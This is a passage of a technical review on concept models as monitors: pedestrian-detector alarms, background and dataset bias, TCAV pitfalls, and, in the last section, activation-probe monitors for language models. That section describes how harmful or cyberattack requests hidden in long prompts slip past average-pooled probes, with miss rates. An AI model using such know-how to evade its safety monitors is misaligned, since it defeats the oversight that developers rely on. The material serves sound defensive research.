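Ordinary cross-entropy also produced good masks, even though it can favour marking nothing when a concept is small. With a threshold tuned on validation images, its set IoU in Mask R-CNN averaged 0.30 over the five parts, compared with 0.27 for the Dice loss. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, cross-entropy averaged 0.24 and the Dice loss 0.26. A model trained with cross-entropy may thus give small parts scores below 0.5 and still rank the right pixels highest. Schwalbe and colleagues used the cross-entropy models for the monitor. The table gives these models' set IoU for each part.

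| Part | Mask R-CNN, tuned threshold | Mask R-CNN, threshold 0.5 | EfficientDet D1, tuned threshold | EfficientDet D1, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.436 | 0.424 | 0.340 | 0.296 |
| Arm | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.305 | 0.242 |
| Leg | 0.326 | 0.264 | 0.310 | 0.246 |
| Ankle | 0.210 | 0.132 | 0.142 | 0.059 |
| Wrist | 0.184 | 0.119 | 0.150 | 0.069 |

The "eye" model has the highest score, although the eye is the smallest part. It may partly be a face model, because the dot for each eye is 5% of body height wide, or about 8.5 centimetres for an adult, and the two dots together cover much of the upper face.

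### How well the alarms match the detectors' errors

To evaluate the alarms, Schwalbe and colleagues counted a pixel as an error if it lay inside a person's labelled box but the detector's score for "person" there was at most 0.5. The pixel-level AUROC was about 0.83 for Mask R-CNN and 0.84 to 0.85 for EfficientDet. Fuzzy truth values did slightly better than true-or-false ones, and calibration improved the results a little further.

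These values probably overstate the monitor's performance in one respect, because many pixels show sky, walls or road, where no concept model responds and the detector makes no error. But the test is harsh in counting a missed person's torso as an error, because the monitor has no concept model for torsos and cannot flag it.

A warning about a whole image is harder to get right. Each image's score was the highest average alarm value in any square of 33 by 33 pixels, about the height of a typical head. An image counted as faulty if errors filled at least half of any such square. The image-level AUROC was only 0.62 to 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and 0.67 to 0.70 for EfficientDet, where guessing would give 0.5.

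Under this definition, an image can count as faulty because a predicted box is 17 pixels too narrow on one side, even if the detector didn't completely miss any pedestrian. The share of faulty images fell from 95% for single pixels to 49% for squares 17 pixels wide and 27.7% for squares 33 pixels wide.

### Comparison with an alarm on every image

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of faulty images that raise an alarm. The F-score combines them:

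Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

F1 weights precision and recall equally, F10 strongly favours recall, and F0.1 strongly favours precision. The monitor's best F10 was 0.975 for Mask R-CNN and 0.993 for EfficientDet. A monitor that raises an alarm on every image can also get a high F10. Its recall is 1, and its precision equals the share of faulty images. If 27.7% of images are faulty, its F1 is 2 × 0.277 / 1.277 = 0.43 and its F10 is 101 × 0.277 / 28.7 = 0.975.

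The share of faulty images must depend on the detector's errors, but Schwalbe and colleagues do not state which detector the 27.7% describes. It fits Mask R-CNN, because all six versions of that detector's monitor had a best F10 of 0.975, exactly what an alarm on every image would score if 27.7% of images were faulty. It cannot describe EfficientDet, whose monitor reached a precision of at least 0.60 at a recall of at least 0.98. If 27.7% of images were faulty, that precision and recall would imply an AUROC of at least 0.73, but the reported values do not exceed 0.70. All versions of EfficientDet's monitor had a best F10 of 0.993, which is what an alarm on every image would score if about 58% of images were faulty.

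The table compares the monitor with this trivial alarm. The alarm's values are calculated from the published figures, not reported in the study, and its values for EfficientDet depend on the 58% estimate.

| Detector and measure | Alarm on every image (calculated) | Best reported monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, F1 | 0.43 | 0.466 |
| Mask R-CNN, F10 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Mask R-CNN, F0.1 | 0.28 | 0.492 |
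| EfficientDet D1, F1 | 0.74 | 0.755 |
| EfficientDet D1, F0.1 | 0.59 | 0.899 |

The F1 scores are barely better than those of an alarm that ignores the image. They are also somewhat inflated, because they use the threshold that worked best on the test images. At the default threshold of 0.5, the best F1 was 0.295 for Mask R-CNN and 0.592 for EfficientDet, both below that alarm's scores. Fuzzy truth values made the biggest difference at this default threshold, where the uncalibrated true-or-false versions reached only 0.146 and 0.421.

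Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that their simple rule recovered most of EfficientDet's errors. This holds at a recall of 0.98, but if 58% of images are faulty, the monitor would have to raise an alarm on up to 95% of all images to reach that recall.

The strongest alarms are much more informative. For EfficientDet, the monitor could reach a precision of at least 0.95 if it only had to find a tenth of the faulty images. Among the 2,693 test images, that would mean roughly 157 faulty images found and 8 false alarms, again assuming that 58% of the images are faulty. The monitor therefore seems better suited to choosing images for an engineer to examine than to deciding whether to trust the detector on a given image.

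### What the lowest-scoring images showed

Schwalbe and colleagues looked through the images with the lowest average truth values, leaving out pixels with almost no alarm. They found three kinds of problem:

- Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box around people whom an object, or their own limbs, visually divided into separate pieces.
- Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets.
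- EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, whether by the viewing angle, an object or the edge of the image.

The first and third suggest what to add to the training data, such as more pictures of people behind posts and fences. The second is harder to interpret because the alarm may be false. A horse also has legs and eyes, so the "leg" model may respond to a horse when the detector correctly reports no person. The fault then lies with the concept model, which responds to more than human legs, or with a rule that makes no exception for animals.

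The reverse rule, that a person should have a body part, can reveal false detections. Schwalbe and colleagues counted a confident prediction as false if labelled people covered less than 20% of its box. By this definition, 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's predictions were false. The check detected them with an AUROC of 0.93 and a best F1 of 0.25, whereas flagging every prediction would give an F1 of about 0.03. The improvement over flagging everything was much clearer than it was for missed people, although the check worked poorly on very small boxes.

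### What the check adds to a safety argument

Before selling an automated car, a manufacturer has to show that it is safe. Schwalbe's dissertation *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), which includes the monitor, describes how carmakers do this with a safety case, which is a convincing argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is adequately safe for a given use and environment. The argument starts from hazards. A car with a pedestrian detector might fail to brake for someone, or brake without reason and cause a rear-end collision. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) names reducing missed pedestrians as the primary safety objective in training, but false alarms matter too because they can cause unnecessary braking.

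Testing and code inspection provide less convincing evidence for neural networks than for ordinary software. A test on one input normally indicates how software will handle similar inputs, but a tiny change to an image can completely alter a network's output. Inspecting the code reveals little about what the network has learned. Requirements such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle" are also hard to state in terms of pixels or an output that contains only bounding boxes.

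Concept models can read body parts from a detector's activations, which makes it possible to check a rule about them. Such checks can form part of a safety case under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020) propose a template for the part of the safety case that covers the network itself. Besides good results on representative tests and robustness to small changes, the template requires evidence that the network uses the right concepts and relates them sensibly. For example, a network that classifies speed limit signs has to distinguish digits, so finding the digits in its activations is evidence that it uses the right concepts. Checking the body part rule can provide evidence that a pedestrian detector relates its concepts sensibly.

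The rule can serve this purpose before the car is on the road. Its average truth value over all test pixels was 0.991 to 0.994 for Mask R-CNN and 0.975 to 0.988 for EfficientDet. Values this close to 1 are not very informative on their own, because the rule is trivially true wherever there is no sign of a body part. They are more useful for comparing detectors, and Mask R-CNN scored higher under every version of the rule.

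The same calculation can monitor the detector while the car is driving. Each alarm has a location, so the car could ignore alarms far from its path instead of discarding the detector's whole output. Some safety cases already depend on information gathered during operation. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes dynamic assurance cases, in which the system keeps evaluating safety properties while it runs.

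The rule also addresses a known weakness of pedestrian detectors, which are worse at finding people whose lower body is hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares how well detectors find pedestrians with and without particular joints hidden. The gap averaged 21.1% for the hips, knees and ankles, 12.2% for the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7% for the head. In a typical case, a parked car hides someone's legs, so the monitor would have to rely on the eyes and arms, which its concept models find better than wrists and ankles.

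### Errors that the monitor shares with the detector

The monitor can raise an alarm only if the activations contain signs of a person the detector missed. If the layers that the concept models read contain no sign of a pedestrian in dark clothes, the score for "body part" is near 0 and the rule is almost perfectly true. The lack of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the road is clear.

This limits how much a safety case can rely on the monitor as a backup. Suppose a detector misses 2 out of 100 pedestrians, and a monitor finds 60% of all pedestrians. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.8 out of 100. But if the monitor found only 10% of the pedestrians the detector misses, both would miss 1.8. The monitor's value as a backup therefore depends on its recall on pedestrians the detector misses, which the set IoU of its concept models does not measure. The image-level results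 for Mask R-CNN give little reason to assume that this recall is high without many false alarms.

A more independent check needs other evidence, such as measurements from a second sensor. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) calculates the radar signal that a vehicle should produce given the position, size and direction an AI system predicts for it, then compares that signal with the measured one. This can expose wrong predictions, but it does not address objects the system missed, because it starts from predicted objects.

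The same paper describes a framework by Keser and colleagues that checks detectors with a separate concept bottleneck model, without using the detectors' activations. A separate model can make different mistakes from the detector, but a dirty camera lens would affect both if they use the same image. Separate concept networks also take more work, according to Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) in *Attack logics, not outputs*, who prefer linear models on existing activations because these need few examples.

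Even an independent monitor depends on the quality of its rules. Schwalbe and colleagues warn that assumptions about anatomy can be biased. For example, a rule that expects everyone to have two visible legs could give a misleading guarantee for wheelchair users. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) instead learns human-readable fuzzy rules about when perception is unreliable, and uses them as evidence during design and as a monitor during driving.

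Another limitation is that the body part rule checks each image separately. If a pedestrian briefly disappears from the detector's output and then returns, that suggests an error even if no single image breaks the rule. Schwalbe and colleagues leave rules about time to future work. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes a way to specify and monitor behaviour using learned representations, but describes writing such specifications as an open challenge.

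### Searching for images that break a rule

A monitor can detect an error only when it occurs. Dankworth and Schwalbe propose searching for errors in advance by making small changes to an image until the network breaks a rule. Their example rule is that a red, octagonal sign is a stop sign. The search uses the rule's fuzzy truth value to determine how to change each pixel to make the rule less true.

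An ordinary attack on a traffic sign classifier succeeds when the network no longer outputs "stop sign". This may happen because the change also stopped the network from recognizing red, in which case the rule that a red, octagonal sign is a stop sign still holds. To break the rule, the altered image must remove "stop sign" from the output while the network still recognizes "red" and "octagonal". Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that any output that counts as a success for this attack also counts as one for the ordinary attack.

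Checking rules can also reveal errors that don't change the network's answer. If the rule is that a stop sign must be octagonal, the search might find an image that the network still classifies as a stop sign although the concept model no longer detects an octagon. Ordinary attacks would miss this image because its class hasn't changed.

Dankworth and Schwalbe expect that retraining on such images could make networks more robust and more consistent with the rules, but they have not yet tested this. As with the horse's legs, a broken rule could come from an error in either the concept model or the main network. The search can break a rule by misleading only the concept model, so someone would have to check which of the two failed before using the image for retraining.

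## Objects on unusual backgrounds and what else a concept model learns

A concept model learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones, which can include the background. A model trained only on foxes in grass may miss a fox on a road, or mark part of the road as a fox, and tests on photographs similar to the training set will not reveal the problem.

### Moving objects onto new backgrounds

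*On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* looks for this problem in 70 concepts, all of them whole objects. Twenty come from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and 50 from ImageNet-S50, a part of ImageNet with outlined objects. The seven main networks are three convolutional image classifiers, two transformers that classify images, and two object detectors. The researchers trained Net2Vec models for every concept and network, using at most 50 outlined pictures per concept. They then cut objects out along their outlines and gave them new backgrounds in three ways:

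- They pasted the object onto a photograph from Places205, a collection of scenes.
- They divided the picture into eight irregular cells and filled each with a piece of a scene, so that the object bordered on several backgrounds at once. Each cell contained the points closest to one of eight random points, a division known as a Voronoi diagram.
- They pasted the object onto pictures from an image generator, which they had prompted for scenes such as jungles, deserts and outer space.

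A photograph of a kitchen may already contain a chair, which the outline of a pasted chair would not include. The researchers therefore discarded a background if an image classifier ranked the concept among its five most likely categories.

To find out which backgrounds make the concept models perform worse, they sorted scenes from Places205 into ten groups and tested the original models on objects pasted onto scenes from each group. The table covers four of the Pascal VOC concepts. Each number is the percentage by which the IoU, averaged over the seven networks, was higher or lower than for the same objects on arbitrary backgrounds.

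| Background group | Examples | Cat | Cow | Potted plant | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Abbeys, office buildings | +2.2 | −3.6 | +1.7 | −7.8 |
| At water | Coasts, docks | −1.1 | +6.1 | +2.2 | +6.4 |
| Botanical | Formal gardens, orchards | −2.5 | +1.3 | −16.5 | +0.6 |
| Field | Wheat fields, golf courses | −1.9 | +8.8 | +0.8 | +14.8 |
| Forest | Rainforests, forest paths | −1.7 | +4.9 | −6.5 | +3.7 |
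| Indoors | Bedrooms, kitchens | +8.4 | −19.1 | +2.0 | −22.8 |
| Machinery | Engine rooms | −0.3 | −17.9 | −10.7 | −32.5 |
| Open lands | Badlands, buttes | −4.2 | +5.4 | +9.2 | +16.6 |
| Road | Crosswalks, highways | +2.1 | +0.2 | +2.4 | −4.9 |
| Snow | Ski slopes, icebergs | −2.1 | +7.9 | +7.4 | +11.4 |

Some backgrounds were hard or easy for nearly every concept. Across all 20 Pascal VOC concepts, the published changes in IoU relative to arbitrary backgrounds average −18% for machinery and +7% for fields. An IoU of 0.50 on arbitrary backgrounds would become 0.41 in an engine room and about 0.54 in a field.

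The researchers find it surprising that animals are easier to mark in fields, where they should blend in, and suspect that the concept models use the field as evidence for the animal. But grand pianos also scored 6% higher in fields, where they rarely stand. A simpler explanation is that objects are easier to mark in a plain field than in a cluttered engine room. The negative examples may also contribute, because most positions around a labelled cow probably show grass, so a concept model for cows is trained on more negative examples of grass than of carpet.

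The concept model for cats did better indoors, while the one for cows did much worse. Clutter cannot explain this difference, because both were tested on the same kinds of rooms. The difference is the clearest sign that concept models depend on an object's usual surroundings. The low score for potted plants in gardens is probably due to a flaw in the test, since gardens contain other plants that are outside the outline of the pasted one.

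### Animals on the road

According to the study, concept models find objects less well on roads, which could hide a detector's failure to notice animals there. The results support the general claim only weakly. On roads, IoU fell by an average of 2.4% for the Pascal VOC concepts and 2.7% for the ImageNet-S50 concepts, which would lower an IoU of 0.50 to about 0.49. The largest drops were for boats (10.9%), street signs (9.7%) and boathouses (9.6%).

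The scores for large animals hardly changed (−2.2% for elephants, −0.9% for red foxes, −0.1% for horses, +0.2% for cows and +0.7% for wild boars). With only 10 or 20 test photographs per concept, changes this small may be due to chance. Roads could still be a problem for a particular detector, but an engineer would have to test it with more pictures to find out.

### Bias from the labelled pictures and bias from the main network

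A concept model may do badly on objects pictured on roads because its labelled pictures contained no roads, or because the main network's activations for an object such as a fox are different on a road. To separate these causes, the researchers trained new concept models on pictures of objects with random backgrounds. Random backgrounds remove the link between an object and its usual surroundings, so any bias that disappears must have come from the concept data, and any that remains may come from the main network.

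Suppose a concept model for foxes has an IoU of 0.50 in fields and 0.40 on roads. After training on random backgrounds, it reaches 0.50 in fields and 0.48 on roads. The labelled pictures account for 0.08 of the original gap of 0.10. The remaining 0.02 could be because the main network represents foxes less clearly on roads, or because foxes are harder to outline there by any method.

The retrained models did clearly better on new backgrounds and little or no worse on the original photographs. Cows, dogs and dining tables were among the concepts that improved most, so the labelled pictures probably caused much of their bias. But the study does not list the retrained models' scores for each background group, so it is unclear how much of the effect of roads or machinery came from the main networks. The study also leaves to future research whether the biases predict mistakes in the main networks'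 own outputs.

The remedy takes little work for anyone who already has outlines of the objects. One new background per training picture was enough, and 32 per picture gave no better results. Pasting also worked about as well as the patchwork and the generated scenes. Someone who has only marked whether each picture contains the object would first have to outline the objects. Partial features such as a leg are harder to handle, because their usual surroundings include the rest of the body, and pasting a whole person onto a new background does not separate the two.

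### One concept vector per picture

Training on many pictures at once gives a single concept vector, even if the main network represents the concept in several ways. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) instead train a separate vector for each picture. The procedure is otherwise almost the same as in Net2Vec. One outlined picture is enough because every position in its activation map is an example of either the concept or the background.

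Such a local vector describes what distinguishes the object from the background in that picture. A cat on a sofa may stand out because it is fluffy, but if a dog is next to it, the vector needs other features to tell them apart. A local vector may therefore fail on other pictures. The useful information is in how the vectors from many pictures are distributed.

Mikriukov and colleagues group similar vectors with standard clustering methods. A single concept vector describes a concept well if all the vectors for that concept lie close together, but if they form several clusters, the concept probably has variants that the network represents differently. For example, the vectors for cars split into clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars. Ordinary training would hide these differences, because even 50 to 100 pictures average out the smaller variants.

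Clusters can also contain more than one concept. In an early transformer layer of DETR, one of the object detectors, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped, and one cluster mixed bicycles with motorcycles. Mikriukov and colleagues measure this with

purity = (vectors from the most common concept in the cluster) / (all vectors in the cluster)

A cluster of seven truck vectors and three car vectors has a purity of 0.7. Inconsistent labels can lower purity even when the network does not confuse the concepts. If people labelled the same vehicle as both a car and a truck, its two outlines would give almost identical vectors. Vectors far from all others of their concept may come from a wrong label, a rare pose or an unusual background, so they are also worth checking.

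The separate clusters for near and distant cars are compatible with Schwalbe's finding that one linear model per body part worked about as well as separate models for each size. Two groups of vectors can be distinct and still similar enough for one vector between them to work for both. The clusters may also partly reflect differences in surroundings, because a local vector reflects the surroundings as well as the car, and a distant car has more road and sky around it.

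The average of the local vectors can replace the single vector from ordinary training. In the background study, these averages had slightly higher IoU than Net2Vec in early layers (0.27 vs. 0.23), middle layers (0.40 vs. 0.38) and late layers (0.48 vs. 0.45). The differences are small compared with the variation between concepts and networks (standard deviation about 0.25). Averaging uses the same outlined pictures, so the information about clusters requires no extra labels.

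### The choice of concept dataset

Collections of pictures can differ in many ways besides background. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the choice of collection matters. Their main network was a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained it once with concept labels from ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and once with labels from Pascal (10,103 pictures), both of which are parts of Broden.

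First, they predicted the network's output from the labelled concepts with a sparse linear model. With ADE20k, the most important concepts for an ice hockey arena included grandstand, goal and ice rink, while with Pascal they were plaything and road. Network Dissection was similarly unstable, as about half of 123 neurons were labelled very differently using the two datasets. One neuron was labelled a pool table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal.

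Concept vectors differed just as much. For 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both collections, the cosine similarity between the two vectors averaged less than 0.1. Yet the concept models worked well on test pictures from their own collection, with an average AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. A high score on these test pictures therefore doesn't mean that another collection would produce a similar vector.

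One cause is that pictures with the same label differ between collections. Pascal's pictures of bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Using classifier weights as vectors may add to the difference, because the weights cancel unrelated variation, which also differs between collections. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test whether differences of means would agree better across collections.

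They recommend concept pictures that resemble the main network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they replaced the scene classifier's last layer with a new one, trained only on pictures from the concept collection to reproduce the network's original outputs. The new layer agreed with the old one on 75.7% of test pictures from ADE20k and 63.7% of those from Pascal. For a bird classifier whose concept pictures came from the same collection as its training data, agreement was 89.3%. This check needs no labels, but if no labelled collection is similar enough, someone has to label the concepts in the main network's own pictures, which can be a lot of work.

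### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

An explanation such as "this is a bathroom because there is a bathtub" suggests that the network first recognized the bathtub. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is implausible if bathtubs are harder to learn than bathrooms. They trained linear concept models on a ResNet18's activations and compared the concept models' average precision with the scene classifier's.

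Precision depends on how common a concept is, so the comparison needs a correction. Suppose a model detects a concept in 80% of the pictures that contain it and in 1% of those that don't. If a tenth of all pictures contain the concept, 90% of the detections are correct, but if only one picture in 365 contains it, 18% are correct. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore calculated average precision as if every concept and every scene occurred in one picture out of 365. For birds, they used one in 200.

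The median score was 7.6% for the Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For the bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. For each of ten randomly chosen scenes, at least one of the five most important concepts in the explanation was harder to learn than the scene itself. For bathrooms, which scored 43.3%, all five were harder to learn: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

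The comparison favours the scenes because the scene classifier's whole network was trained to recognize them, whereas the concept models were linear and some had little more than ten positive examples. The concept models also read the last layer before the output, where averaging over positions weakens the signal from small objects. A low score for bathtubs could therefore mean that the concept needs more labels or a model that reads each position separately, rather than that the network ignores bathtubs. Still, an explanation is unreliable if it depends on a concept model that cannot find bathtubs reliably.

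Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This requires no labels beyond those for testing each concept, but it can leave few concepts to explain a class. For bathrooms, none of the five concepts would remain. The alternative is to label more examples of the difficult concepts and test again.

### How many concepts people can use

Even accurate concepts do not help if there are too many of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online, who on average knew little about machine learning. Three groups saw photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could find. The program then added up the weights of the ticked concepts for each of four possible scenes, and the scene with the highest total counted as the prediction of the network's output. A fourth group saw ten example pictures per scene instead of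 concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per picture | Share of present concepts found | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

The researchers chose photographs for which the correct concepts always lead to the correct prediction. All the mistakes in the first three rows therefore came from people overlooking concepts or seeing ones that were not there. Guessing would give 25%, so the explanations were useful, but barely more useful than example pictures. With 25 people in each of the two groups, the difference between 64.8% and 60.0% could easily be due to chance.

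The participants also chose how many concepts they wanted, trading shorter explanations against longer ones that matched the network's outputs more often. About 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying below 32, although they expect that developers looking for faults may accept longer explanations. Using fewer concepts also reduces the number of labels needed.

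### Concepts that occur together

If two concepts usually appear in the same pictures, a model for one of them may partly detect the other. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied this with computer-generated pictures of simple objects. They trained a network on each of three versions of the dataset. In the first, colour and shape were independent. In the second, every red object was a triangle, but some triangles were other colours. In the third, every red object was a triangle and every triangle was red.

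The concept vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as repeated vectors for the same concept. The vectors for different colours often had negative similarity, since an object has only one colour. A vector for "red" therefore also represents "not blue" and "not green".

Nicolson and colleagues then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangle". In the first network, only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers. In the second, red did as well, although colour is not part of the class definition. The second network recognized all 2,374 striped triangles among its 5,000 test pictures, whatever their colour. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably did not use red and that the TCAV score was misleading.

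This is plausible but not certain. In the second collection, every red object is a triangle, so a network could use red as additional evidence of a triangle without making a mistake. Pictures of striped red squares would settle the question, because only a network that uses red should tend to mistake them for striped triangles.

Training on such counterexamples is also the most direct remedy. A concept model trained on examples that include red squares and blue triangles can learn to treat colour and shape separately, provided that the activations distinguish them. If the unusual combination is rare, photographs of it are hard to collect.

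### The negative examples of skin lesions

The negative examples can change the meaning of a concept vector as much as the positive ones. Nicolson and colleagues found this with a ResNet-50 that recognized melanoma with an AUROC of 0.91. They used 70 pictures for each of 12 medical concepts that experts had labelled, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. They also labelled three concepts that should not affect a diagnosis: dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the picture.

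With random pictures as negative examples, the models for the medical concepts were 50% to 65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. When Nicolson and colleagues instead used pictures that the experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, still below the 80% to 90% for the corners, borders and rulers.

But the better models no longer measured the concepts they were named after. The vectors for regular and irregular vascular structures were each other's closest match, though the concepts are opposites. Their similarity was 0.11, while the vector for regular structures had a similarity of zero or less with every other concept. This is probably because both models had the same negative examples, pictures without any vascular structures, so both partly learned to detect whether such structures were present.

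The TCAV scores did not reveal this problem. Irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect, and the scores were similar with both kinds of negative examples. Without the comparison of vectors, the results would have looked like evidence that the network uses the same features as doctors. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical vectors can give meaningful scores.

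Comparing vectors requires no new labels, only some knowledge of which concepts should be similar. One could separate regular from irregular structures by using each as the negative examples for the other, as relative TCAV does. This also requires no new labels here, but the resulting vector would describe only the difference between the two.

### Different answers from different layers

TCAV measures sensitivity in one layer at a time, and ideally its results would not depend on the choice of layer. Nicolson and colleagues call two concept vectors consistent if, for every input, adding the first in an earlier layer has exactly the same effect as adding the second in a later one.

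Non-linear layers normally make it impossible for vectors in two layers to be consistent. Suppose the later layer outputs max(0, a), where a is an activation in the earlier one. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the output at 0, so no single step in the later layer matches both. Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistent vectors exist only if the computation between the layers is linear, except for a component that repeats with each step along the vector. They consider this condition unlikely to hold in a trained network.

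To measure how often layers disagree in practice, they used

consistency = |2 × (share of layers that score above random vectors) − 1|

The consistency is 1 if the TCAV scores in all layers are above that of random vectors or all are below it, and 0 if the layers are evenly split. If four out of five layers have a score above that of random vectors, it is |2 × 0.8 − 1| = 0.6. The average was 0.84 for the generated pictures and 0.87 for 16 concepts and 6 classes in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but 23% of the values for the generated pictures and 14% of those for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower.

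In the melanoma network, TCAV scores from one layer suggested that a ruler made a diagnosis of melanoma more likely, while scores from another suggested that it made the diagnosis less likely. The two layers' concept models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so accuracy did not indicate which result to trust. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing TCAV scores for several layers, which takes more computation but no more labels, since the same pictures serve for every layer. This can reveal contradictions like this one, but it doesn't show which result is right.

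### Concepts tied to one part of the picture

TCAV's concept vectors can also depend on where the concept appears, because they have separate weights for each position in a convolutional layer. If the labelled stripes are always on the left, the weights on the right stay close to zero, and the vector represents "stripes on the left". Net2Vec shares weights across positions, so it cannot have this problem in the same form.

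Nicolson and colleagues show this dependence by mapping the length of the weight vector at each position. For the melanoma network, the weights for the medical concepts were largest in the centre, where the lesions are. The weights for dark corners were largest in the corners in earlier layers, as they should be. The weights for dark borders were large only at the top, which suggested that the model would miss dark borders elsewhere.

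They flipped the training pictures at random, horizontally and vertically, which needs no new labels, and retrained the concept models. The models became more accurate and their TCAV scores were significant in more layers, but the maps for dark borders hardly changed. The main network itself may therefore represent dark borders differently at the top of the picture.

Vectors that depend on position can also be used to test the main network. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on the generated pictures to recognize striped triangles only on the left. The TCAV score for stripes on the left was high, while the score for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from that of random vectors. An engineer could use the same comparison to check whether a network that should ignore position does so. The comparison requires examples of the concept in each position, but these can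 be made without further labelling by blanking out part of a picture.

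## Language model monitors and how many examples they need

Developers of language models use concept models as monitors that flag certain conversations, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts that developers most want to detect, so they usually generate training examples with other language models. This makes extra examples easy to produce, but they may not resemble the conversations the monitor classifies in use.

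### One vector for every token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer outputs one vector per token, which reflects that token and the text before it. A concept model can therefore follow a concept token by token. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) did this for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. In one story, the score for ambition rose above 0.5 when new words implied ambition and fell below it when the text moved on.

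A monitor usually has to give one answer for a whole conversation, so it must combine the tokens. This step is called pooling. The simplest method is to average the scores of all n tokens:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the token vectors, and w and b are the weights and bias of an ordinary linear concept model. Another option is to use only the highest token score. Softmax pooling is a compromise that takes a weighted average, where each token's weight grows exponentially with its score. Attention pooling learns a second vector that sets the weights. These methods keep each token's score linear but make the conversation's score nonlinear.

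Suppose five tokens of a harmful request score 3 each, every other token scores −1, and the monitor raises an alarm when the pooled score is above 0. The table gives the pooled score for a short text and a long text that contain the request.

| Pooling | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Softmax | 2.0 | −0.9 |
| Highest score | 3 | 3 |

Averaging misses the request in both texts, and softmax pooling misses it in the long one. Taking the highest score detects it in both, but would also flag a harmless text if a single token scored above 0.

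### High-stakes conversations and cyberattacks

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained concept models to detect high-stakes situations, where a language model's output could have serious real-world consequences. An example is a person asking a chatbot for medical advice. The concept models read a middle layer of the main network, Llama-3.3-70B.

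GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Its first examples relied too much on particular words to signal high or low stakes, so McKenzie and colleagues had it invent situations first, then write messages for each in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily.

On six datasets from other sources, the best concept models had an average AUROC above 0.91. They performed similarly to a medium-sized language model used as a monitor, with about a millionth of the computation. The filtering did not remove every misleading cue. The attention-pooled model classified a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

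Adding only 32 labelled conversations from the collection the monitor would be used on clearly improved its scores. The synthetic examples remained useful even when 256 conversations from that collection were available. Plain averaging worked best with small training sets, while softmax and attention pooling needed more examples to reach their best scores.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors for requests that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Such requests resemble legitimate security work and ordinary programming, so the training data included similar but harmless requests, such as a question about how a past data breach happened. The study mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its findings informed the monitors that Google deployed.

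Long prompts caused the same problem as in the table above. After training on short texts, a linear model with averaging missed 99% of attacks hidden in whole code repositories, and an attention-pooled model missed 88%. A design that takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens missed only 3% with the same training examples, but it also has hidden layers, so it is not linear. A version that used the highest-scoring tokens missed none of these attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

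Training the attention-pooled model on long prompts also reduced the misses, to 1.3%, but took 22 times as much compute. Better pooling can thus replace long training prompts, but Kramár and colleagues conclude that monitors also need training data from diverse sources to work broadly.

### Learning curves for three concepts

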